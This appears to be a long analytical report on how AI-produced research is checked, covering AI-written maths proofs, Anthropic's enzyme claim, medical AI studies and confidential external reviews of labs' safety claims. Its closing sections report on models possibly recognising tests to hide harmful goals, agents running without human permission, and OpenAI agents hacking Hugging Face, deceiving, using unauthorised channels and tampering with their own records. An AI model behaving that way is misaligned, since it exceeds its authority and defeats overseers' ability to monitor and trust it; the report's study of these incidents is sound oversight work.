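Since nobody can read everything, one way to judge the collection is to pick some manuscripts at random and check them thoroughly. Suppose a group of mathematicians checks 60 of the 719 remaining manuscripts and finds no fatal error. If a share *p* of all the manuscripts were wrong, the chance of picking 60 good ones would be about (1 − p)⁶⁰. To find the largest share that is still plausible, set that chance to 5%:

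(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The group could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the manuscripts are wrong. But 4.9% of 719 is 35 manuscripts, and the group would have no idea which ones. (An exact calculation, which allows for the sample being a noticeable part of the collection, gives 33.)

A single bad manuscript among the 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%, or about 55 manuscripts. If readers catch only nine out of ten fatal errors, the limit for a clean sample of 60 is about 39 bad manuscripts. Lowering the limit to seven would require a clean sample of about 225, even if readers caught every fatal error. If a specialist needs a week to check one manuscript, checking 225 would take that person more than four years.

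The group could save effort by leaving the manuscripts with Lean proofs out of its sample, since those need only a check that the formal statement is the right one. If the 42% applies to manuscripts, about 417 have no Lean proof. Finding no bad manuscripts in a sample of 60 from those would imply that at most about 20 of the 417 are bad. The group should also sample across families, because related manuscripts can share a mistake, as the three withdrawn papers did.

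The sample has to be random. OSVerify found no false conclusions in the eleven preprints it checked, but all of them concerned central problems. Even in a random sample of eleven, that result would be consistent with an error rate of up to 24%. Buzzard's thirty all came from number theory, so they are useful to number theorists but a poor guide to the rest.

A good audit would help someone decide whether the collection deserves attention, but it would not make any particular manuscript safe to build on. The results mathematicians want to use are rarely typical, and a long proof of a famous conjecture has more places to go wrong than a short proof of a minor lemma. If a new theorem relies on five of the manuscripts, and each independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is about a 23% chance that at least one is wrong. Anyone who relies on a result therefore has to check it, by reading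 its proof or comparing its Lean version with the paper.

### The cost of unread proofs

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to publishing on this scale at all, even if the proofs are right. They call the release an industrial pollution of mathematics. They argue that people can only read so much, and that so many dense proofs make it impossible for them to separate the important results from the rest.

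The argument goes back to a 1979 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis. As *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) summarises it, mathematicians trust a theorem because many people have read it, doubted it, simplified it, taught it and used it. Formal proofs that computer programs work correctly are too long and dull to be examined in this way, so they can't earn the same trust. Many people thought the later success of languages such as Lean had refuted the argument. DeMillo and Lipton now apply it to AI-written mathematics, under the headings of specification, regress and utility.

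The old argument is now much weaker on correctness. Nobody read the 17 million lines of Lean in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, yet mathematicians are more certain of it than of most theorems whose proofs they have read. People still have to judge the formal statement, and *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* argues that this judgement matters more as machines take over the rest of the work, because more depends on it.

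DeMillo and Lipton's argument about attention is stronger, since referees struggled with long proofs well before AI. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which ran to hundreds of pages plus computer calculations. After years of work, the referees of a leading journal could not certify the whole proof.

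AI has since made the reviewing load much heavier. William Kretschmer of the University of Texas at Austin reviewed papers for SODA 2027, an algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than it expected. His *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes a pile of 42 papers, of which at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Six were easy to dismiss. The other six were harder to spot, and one got good scores from experts who had read only its polished opening pages, although the later proofs had no substance. One team admitted that it had never read its own paper and had wanted to see whether it would get past the referees. These were conference papers by anonymous authors, so they are not evidence of the quality of OpenAI's manuscripts, but both depend on the same limited pool of reviewers.

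Mathematicians can't ignore manuscripts they have no time to read. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, describes the position of a young researcher whose problem appears in the repository with an unchecked proof. The problem may be solved, or it may reopen when someone finds a mistake, and the researcher could lose years by guessing wrong. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, compares learning that a solution exists to a film spoiler, because nobody can explore the problem in the same way afterwards. The Association for Human Mathematics, a campaign group, called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

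The argument for early release is that other people can correct and use a public proof. OpenAI fixed or withdrew 17 manuscripts within a day of publishing them, perhaps in at least some cases because of outside readers. The Weil class manuscript (the eightfold paper) had been finished for weeks by then. In the same month, *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) searched 38 of the families, about a tenth of the release, for lemmas and constructions that other mathematicians could reuse. It recorded what each one built on and whether it had a Lean proof. It left the correctness and novelty of the ideas for later study, so it is a guide to what to read rather than a review.

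thezvi thinks the proofs must be fairly reliable, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few had turned up. That is reasonable evidence about the famous problems, which attracted many readers. It is weak evidence about a manuscript that perhaps nobody outside OpenAI has opened. Sutherland's view falls in between. He expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

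Withholding the results would also have caused problems. In September OpenAI had announced that its model had solved more than 100 open problems but did not name them, which left mathematicians wondering whether the problems they were working on were included. The October release at least ended that uncertainty. GPT-6 Astra had found a first proof of one conjecture on 27 September, and Constantin Kogler of the Institute for Advanced Study and a colleague had spent ten days understanding and rewriting it. Kogler was writing up the result when he learned that OpenAI had published a proof. He posted their paper four hours later and thinks it is much better than OpenAI's.

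As a compromise, Townsend suggested first releasing only the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. That would have kept the three withdrawn papers out of the first batch and let readers start with results whose proofs they didn't need to check. It would also have delayed more than half of the main results, and mathematicians working on those problems would not have known that OpenAI had an answer. OpenAI could have avoided most of that harm by publishing a list of the remaining problems at the same time, marked as unchecked.

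## Scientific and medical results, and what journal review adds

Unlike a proof, a paper in biology or medicine reports on things the reader can't see, such as cells or patients. Outsiders can reanalyze the accompanying dataset and may find a miscounted column or a pattern that disappears under a different method. They can't tell from the data whether the samples were contaminated, or whether the result would hold in another laboratory or in other patients. Finding that out requires new measurements in a laboratory or clinic. If the paper also describes how an AI system reached the result, outsiders need the model to check that description.

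### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic published a blog post and a preprint about a set of genes in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

One of the genes makes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. That gene sits next to a partner gene and an array of short, evenly spaced DNA repeats. Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. The array looks like the one in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

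Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that Anthropic's team began the search with a single brief, asking Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. For each task, one agent did the work and a second reviewed it. Over 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions recovered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. An agent found ART while following a side path. It was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats and searched the literature for anything similar.

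The repeats come in runs of 3 to 21 copies, and anyone with the phage sequences can look for them. Outsiders can also check some of the evidence that the array does something. Anthropic's scientists found in the lab that the phage transcribes the array into distinct short RNAs. In published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, they then found that the short RNAs made up to 8% of all the RNA the phage had produced fifteen minutes after infection. The second finding is easier to trust because Anthropic did not make those measurements and anyone can reanalyse them.

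Nobody has shown what ART is for. The team writes in the preprint that they have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. Another laboratory could make the enzyme and test whether it copies RNA, or delete the genes from a phage and test whether the phage still multiplies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the preprint. He wrote on X that the company suspected the system "could represent a new gene editing mechanism", and shares in gene-editing companies fell. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that he told the UN Security Council the finding was "preliminary" but might have uses in gene therapy. In a CNN story carried by Scripps News, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang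 of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, thought the finding was worth investigating further, but his remark is weaker evidence of independent approval because Anthropic chose to publish it.

Anthropic's documents also give different impressions of how much Claude did. According to the blog post, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the lab work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) points out that the preprint describes two phases: a search that ran without human intervention, and a later analysis phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Amodei said Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

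Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work for Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. People with that background know which enzyme family is worth searching and which of 19 reports to take into the lab. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave Claude more credit because it had to decide for itself what was interesting in the data. An outsider could learn more by giving the same model the same brief several times and counting how often it finds ART. That would require Anthropic's prompt and agent software, and a budget for about 200 million tokens per run.

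### The Copenhagen researcher's claim

Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same thing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times story, reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large phages called jumbo phages, and his colleagues nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The group had not published any of this, though he said they had known about the repeats for more than a year.

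Anthropic accepts that the enzyme itself was known. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company considers the array and an additional protein of unknown function to be new. Mestre says his group already knew about the array. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Claude's literature search could not have found work that existed only in drafts and conversations between specialists.

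Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and says he could not prove that it did. He sees two possible explanations. Either his group's material somehow reached Claude's training data, or the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He finds the second more plausible. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists have no access to those conversations.

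The released material doesn't show which of these accounts is right, since a phage's DNA is the same whoever noticed the repeats first. Mestre could establish when his group knew about them by showing dated drafts and code to someone both sides trust. To test his second explanation, an outsider would need Anthropic's full prompt and the agents' logs. His first explanation is harder to test. Someone could ask the model about jumbo-phage repeats without giving it the database, much as OpenAI tested models for memorised SWE-bench problems, but a model can use something it learned in training without being able to recite it. Only an audit of the training data would come close to settling it.

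A third explanation is coincidence. Research groups often reach the same result independently, and both groups were studying the same family of enzymes. Finkelstein still thinks the allegation is serious enough that many scientists may hesitate to give unpublished results to these tools.

Journal referees could insist on a test of the enzyme's activity and require Anthropic to publish the prompt. They would probably also know people such as Mestre and Shipman. But like everyone else, they would see none of the training data.

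### Rating reports about the mouse brain

A month later OpenAI, the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research reported an analysis whose authors presented its findings as leads for laboratory tests. They started from an atlas in which scientists had disrupted 1,947 disease-associated genes in the brains of young mice and recorded the effects across more than 7.7 million cells. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) describes the preprint, which the team posted on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers. In 32 minutes, 1,946 agents running GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life-science research, connected the disruptions with the scientific literature. (The two nearly identical numbers count different things.)

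One lead concerned a gene called *Dctn1*. Disrupting it increased the activity of genes involved in making cholesterol, and the researchers suggested that cholesterol transport might be connected with neurodegeneration, the gradual loss of nerve cells. Anyone with the atlas data can check whether the cholesterol-making genes became more active, but the suggested connection is a hypothesis that the researchers say needs experiments.

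The team gave experts 20 matched pairs of reports, each with one from the large group of agents and one from a single agent. The experts did not know which was which. In 60 judgments, they preferred the group's report 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, and called the other five ties.

That margin is unlikely to be due to chance. Three experts reading the same pair will tend to agree, so the 60 judgments carry less information than 60 separate tests would. But even if the experts always agreed, the result would amount to 15 wins in 20 pairs. If neither kind of report were better, the group would win at least 15 pairs only about 2% of the time.

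But the experts were rating how good a report looked to a knowledgeable reader. A wrong explanation can be well written and thoroughly referenced, so the ratings do not establish that either kind of report got the biology right. The experts may also have been able to tell the two kinds apart even with the labels hidden. In the largest workload, the group cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11, so a reader could easily have distinguished their reports by length or by the reference list.

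The comparison also includes no report written by a person. The preprint's estimate that one person would need months to a year depends almost entirely on assumed times for reviewing each disruption and each paper, and nobody timed a person doing the work. At 20 minutes for each of 1,947 disruptions, the work would take about 16 weeks of full-time effort, and at an hour each it would take about 49 weeks.

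A better test would be to have the agents predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, register the predictions, and then run a random sample of the experiments. The proportion of correct predictions would measure the agents' accuracy, which the ratings could not. This test would require mice and far more resources than 32 minutes of computing.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Readers can compare the preprint on Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO with the version later published in a journal. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) posted the preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, in June 2025. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise for doctors and AI systems. The doctor or AI system sees a short description of a patient, then asks questions or orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A language model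 called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only the information requested. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the true one and scores it on a five-point scale, with four or more counting as correct. Each visit and test has a price.

MAI-DxO has one model play a panel of doctors. One member keeps the list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, and others watch the costs and check for mistakes. With OpenAI's o3, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of cases correctly at a simulated cost of about $2,400 each. With the most expensive settings, it reached 85.5%. The comparison group of 21 practising American and British physicians averaged 20%, at about $2,960 each case.

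The physicians' figure depended heavily on the rules. The physicians were generalists who could not use search engines, textbooks or AI tools. Microsoft said it imposed these restrictions to measure unaided human performance, but a real doctor facing a baffling patient looks things up and calls a specialist. The cases were also unusual, because the *New England Journal* picks ones that are hard and instructive. None of the patients was healthy, so the test could not show whether MAI-DxO would raise false alarms about healthy people.

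*Science* published the reviewed study on 22 October 2026. Microsoft AI (2026) reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that the physicians in the new comparison had reference materials and that the study added more typical emergency cases.

| Version and cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, hard journal cases, physicians without references | 80% | 20% | 60 | 4.0 |
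| *Science*, hard journal cases, physicians with references | 83% | 36% | 47 | 2.3 |
| *Science*, more typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 | 1.7 |

MAI-DxO's score hardly changed between the two versions, but the physicians did much better in the second, so the ratio between their scores, which had made headlines in 2025, fell by almost half. MAI-DxO's advantage was smaller still on the kind of patient a doctor is more likely to see, although 33 points is still a large difference.

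Access to references probably explains part of the physicians' improvement from 20% to 36%, but a change in the doctors or the cases would also change the figure. Readers also cannot tell how much of the new design came from referees, because *Science* has traditionally kept referees' reports confidential and Microsoft may have chosen to answer critics of the preprint before the journal asked.

No referee could check how well the game imitates medical practice. When a player orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. A referee can read the gatekeeper's instructions, but nobody knows what the real test would have shown. The game also leaves out examining a frightened patient or noticing that one is withholding something. Finding out whether MAI-DxO helps patients would take a trial comparing patients whose care uses it with patients whose care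 does not.

The journal version appeared nearly 16 months after the preprint. By then OpenAI had replaced o3 several times and released GPT-6 Astra. The delay matters less for MAI-DxO than it would for a single model, because the panel is a method that can run on newer models. Nori and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

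### DeepSeek-R1 and its referees

DeepSeek's R1 paper shows more clearly what referees can do, because *Nature* published their reports alongside it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) submitted *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* on 14 February 2025, three weeks after posting the preprint. Eight referees assessed the paper, which *Nature* accepted in July and published on 17 September.

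The referees' requests mostly produced better documentation. They objected to language that described the model as if it were a person, and DeepSeek toned it down. They asked what kinds of data had gone into training, and the final version describes them in more detail. They also raised the possibility that the training data contained test questions. DeepSeek explained how it had filtered these out and added results on tests released after R1, which could not have been in the training data.

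A referee also noted that the manuscript said little about safety, a serious omission for a model that anyone can download and modify. DeepSeek added an evaluation comparing R1 with rival models. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as much better when an external system screens questions and answers. The moderate rating applies to people who download R1, because they get the model without the screening system.

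The published version also gives the cost of teaching R1 to reason, which the preprint did not. Scientific American reports that this cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

The referees were better placed than most reviewers of AI research because they could download R1 and try it. They could not repeat the training, which used 512 specialised chips, and had to take its cost on trust. They also lacked the complete training data, so they could not confirm that the contamination filter had worked or rule out that R1 had learned from the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's denial that R1 had learned from that output is now on the public record, and anyone who later finds contrary evidence can hold the company to it. Similarly, the reviewed version of Humanity's Last Exam in *Nature* includes its organisers' response to an outside audit of their answer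 key.

By September the model described in the paper was out of date, so the reviewed scores were of little use to anyone choosing a model that autumn. In May, while the paper was still under review, DeepSeek released an updated R1 that scored 81% on GPQA Diamond, up from 71.5% for the original. In August it released V3.1, a newer model that could answer with or without extended reasoning, and OpenAI released GPT-5, which had a published score of 85.7% on the same test.

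The account of the training method held up much better. Other labs had been adapting the method since the preprint came out, and with the extra detail in the journal version they could see more exactly what DeepSeek had done. In January 2026 DeepSeek replaced its 22-page preprint with an 86-page version so that readers without access to the journal could also read the fuller account.

### The dispute over AI and doctors

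Publication in a respected journal doesn't end an argument, as a paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) showed in September 2026. In it, Ezekiel Emanuel, a prominent bioethicist, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, drew on hundreds of studies of AI in medicine. According to Landymore (2026), in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*, they expect AI working alone to give better care in the thinking parts of medicine than a doctor would, with or without AI's help.

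They argue that AI already surpasses doctors at five basic tasks, including getting relevant information from patients, making diagnoses and managing chronic disease. They predict that the gap will widen, given how fast AI has improved since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They therefore expect doctors who can overrule AI to do so wrongly more and more often, so that keeping people in the loop will make care worse.

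John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected to the *JAMA* paper in an interview with *Wired*. He said some of the studies were simulations, when the standard for medical evidence is a blinded experiment. He said others contradicted the paper's conclusion, such as a February article in *Nature* that found most patients had trouble getting the expertise they needed from a chatbot. The association sees potential in the tools but wants doctors to govern the plan of care. It represents doctors, whose work is at stake, and it also publishes *JAMA*.

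Whyte's first objection applies to MAI-DxO because the *Science* study is a simulation, and an 83% score in a game with a gatekeeper cannot establish that AI alone gives better care. Emanuel and Khosla have a fair reply to his second objection. Journal studies usually test models about a year old, as Iacono's sample suggested, so an article from February 2026 may understate what patients can get from a chatbot now.

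That reply has limits. The February study found a problem in the conversation between patient and machine, and even if a model knows more medicine, the patient may not mention the symptom that matters. In the diagnosis game, the player always gets an accurate answer to a well-chosen question, but patients forget things and often don't know which details are important. If AI-only care fails for this reason, higher scores on simulated cases will not show the problem.

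Emanuel and Khosla's strongest claim is that AI alone beats a doctor who uses AI. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to a doctor, AI, or both, and compare their health afterwards. Neither adding more simulations to a literature survey nor peer reviewing the survey can provide that comparison.

### The Clay Institute's two-year wait

Mathematicians have a slower procedure for their most famous problems. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a solution for a Millennium Prize only after it has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians generally accept it.

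The delay gives readers time to find mistakes that the referees missed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis no longer needs it for that purpose, because several independent programs have checked the proof, but the delay still gives people time to understand the argument and work out who deserves credit for its ideas. The rules also keep a lab from certifying its own result, because they require general acceptance as well as publication, and a lab can arrange only the publication.

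A mathematician can win a Millennium Prize for a proof without writing the paper that qualifies it. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years filling in the details and published full accounts. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him the prize in 2010, but he turned it down.

On the day Alpöge posted his code and a four-page note, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. The institute must wait two years after a qualifying account is published before it can consider a prize, so if a journal published one in 2027, it could not consider a prize before 2029.

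## Confidential review of safety claims and security findings

A journal can review only the evidence a lab is willing to send, and some of the evidence behind safety claims is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. A lab can instead show that evidence in confidence to a few outsiders, who publish only their conclusions.

Usually the lab invites the reviewers, decides which documents and staff they see, and can remove confidential details from what they write. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) note that each review has its own contract and that the public rarely learns the terms. Readers have to trust that the lab showed the reviewers a fair selection, that the reviewers understood it, and that they would have objected if the lab had cut something important.

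Most of the examples below involve METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It takes no payment from companies for these assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. METR therefore doesn't risk losing fees if it criticizes a company, but it does need companies to invite it to do further assessments.

### Three levels of disclosure

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues propose in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026) that the fewer people who can see the evidence for a safety claim, the weaker the claim should be. Their paper, addressed to the AI conference NeurIPS, covers claims that a powerful model is below a danger threshold, has adequate safeguards or is safe enough to release. The proposal applies to a test score only when someone uses it to support one of those conclusions.

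| Level | When it applies | Who sees the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release creates no serious risk | Everyone | The full conclusion |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but outsiders can review the evidence in confidence | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary, the reasons for redactions and a statement of what the reviewers examined | A strong but qualified conclusion |
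| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | Nobody outside the lab; the public gets the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, never that a model is below a threshold or safe to release |

Authors would list each claim separately, so one paper could contain claims at all three levels. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model. Its developers say training raised its refusals of dangerous requests from 71% to 94% on a public test, a claim anyone can check. They also say it stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. A panel sees those prompts and supports the claim with caveats, including that the grading model disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample. At that rate, they would disagree on nearly 200 of the 2,400 answers, enough to matter if the result were close to the threshold. The developers also report 90 days of use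 without worsening incidents, which may appear only as context.

Keeping evidence secret doesn't make a claim less likely to be true, but it gives outsiders less reason to believe it. Under the rule, a lab with excellent evidence on its most dangerous tests might have to make its weakest statement about them, even though the public most wants answers there. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this drawback, and would let reviewers challenge a lab that classified its evidence as more sensitive than it was.

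### Whether a conference could host the reviews

A conference has no secure storage, no legal agreements for handling dangerous material, and a tight schedule. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that NeurIPS lacks the infrastructure. In its first year, their plan would only add questions to the form that authors fill in. In the second, a panel of five to seven people would review at most five papers, and a government AI institute, an evaluator such as METR or a university laboratory would hold the material. Panel members would work on the host's systems, which would log their access, and could not keep copies.

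This solves the storage problem, but finding the time and the people looks harder. The estimate is 40 to 60 hours per paper, shared among the panel. When METR investigated one incident at OpenAI, three people spent six days there, or roughly 144 hours, and still left most of the reading to AI. Investigating an incident is a bigger job than reviewing a paper, but the comparison suggests the estimate is low. Panel members also could not review any case involving a co-author from the past five years or a funder from the past two. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the labs.

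Labs could also publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that labs submit their most significant work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of research methods, but the claims labs use to justify releasing a model appear in its system card, which the lab publishes itself. Five reviews a year seem feasible, but they would seldom cover the most important claims. The three levels could still be useful without the conference, since a regulator or journalist can apply them to a system card the day it comes out.

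### Outside readers of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic came close to the controlled level in 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own could help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) redacted passages that it thought would help people misuse its models, or would reveal commercial secrets for too little public benefit. It showed METR the full text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR also received an internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance.

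Both documents went through several revisions as the two sides talked, but readers saw only the final versions. The next review was easier to follow because METR (2026) published separate assessments of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one as it stood on 11 February and the other as METR received it on 3 March. METR told readers to rely on the first assessment because it covered the report as Anthropic had originally sent it.

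METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes all five redactions without revealing what they hid. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside. None of the redacted text had much influence on METR's conclusions.

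METR assessed 15 of Anthropic's claims and found significant weaknesses in the reasoning behind eight. It still agreed or mostly agreed with 14, including the main conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. Those tests are reassuring only if the model can't fool them, and METR worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested.

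Through private letters, METR learned facts that were not in the public report. Anthropic told METR that its scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of them. Staff had then checked those tasks by hand, which eased METR's concern. Anthropic also disclosed that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems and that the published score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

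In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic argument, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development. It accepted the conclusion but not the case for it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests had since shown the model's limits and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

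Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, received more outside scrutiny than most models. Anthropic published a technical report and an updated risk assessment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluated the model's hacking ability, and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published its own assessment. Still, Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that key sections of the risk report stayed redacted, that Anthropic relied largely on its own methods to measure the model's abilities, and that outsiders could not reproduce the results behind its safety claims. Government testers examine the model themselves, which reduces the need to trust the lab, but their findings about hacking don't show whether the redacted passages support the lab's conclusions on other risks.

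According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body separate from the board of directors, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The trust had not asked for one when the article appeared, and Anthropic had redacted an incident from its latest report.

### The right to leave quietly

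In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint review by METR, giving it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation robust.

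Companies could remove or anonymise their own confidential information, but they had no right to approve the final text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made only small changes for accuracy or to add information. METR had more editorial freedom than in its earlier reviews.

Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. Readers therefore can't tell whether four companies took part from the start, or whether a fifth left after seeing its private results. METR also noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. A commenter said, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the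 evaluation." The published conclusion was still unflattering, which is some evidence that these terms didn't suppress the main finding.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

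OpenAI first offered the three investigators two days on its premises. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it let them come back twice, and the number of agent transcripts they had seen rose from about 285 to about 1,300. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the start as 7 July, the date from which nearly all the transcripts came. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either. They also could not investigate how training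 had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using the model. METR could read what the agents had done and the reasons they had written down, but it could not change the instructions to see whether the agents would act the same way again.

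METR had far too much material to read by hand, so it gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents. Sol made errors that the investigators missed for some time. In one case it described an agent's malicious action without making the agent's deception clear. METR found no sign that Sol had lied, but could not rule it out.

METR tested whether OpenAI's selection of the evidence was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' board and trying to trace each one to a transcript. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any reviewer can use this kind of check instead of taking a lab's word that it has handed over everything.

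OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the basic terms of the investigation. METR's private version quoted over 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR stated that no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions. It also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgement calls while drafting the report.

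Readers disagreed about whether the investigation was really independent. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to the narrow scope, the small team and OpenAI's control over the text. One wanted AI companies to give investigators the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after accidents. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return for more data. The critics are right that OpenAI set the boundaries, but within them METR still published a detailed account of agents cheating and tampering with their own records. Outsiders would have found this much harder to establish from OpenAI's report alone.

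### What labs promise in writing

A lab that allows one good review may not allow the next. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on how firmly each policy commits the company to good practice. Anthropic scored highest, at 50%, on letting third parties replicate tests of a model's abilities, and OpenAI scored 25%. Both companies kept the right to decide whether to allow such replication. All 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings independently and without suppression.

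G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% on external audits because it promised one every year. The scorers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's policy, so readers may want to discount that score. Anthropic scored 75% for a review about once a year, but that review checks only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they reduce risk.

These scores cover companies' written promises, not what they do. They also cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the April 2026 version commits Anthropic to giving external reviewers a less redacted version of its risk reports. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published policy, but a company that writes that it "may" invite outside testers has promised very little that it could break.

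### The case for audits

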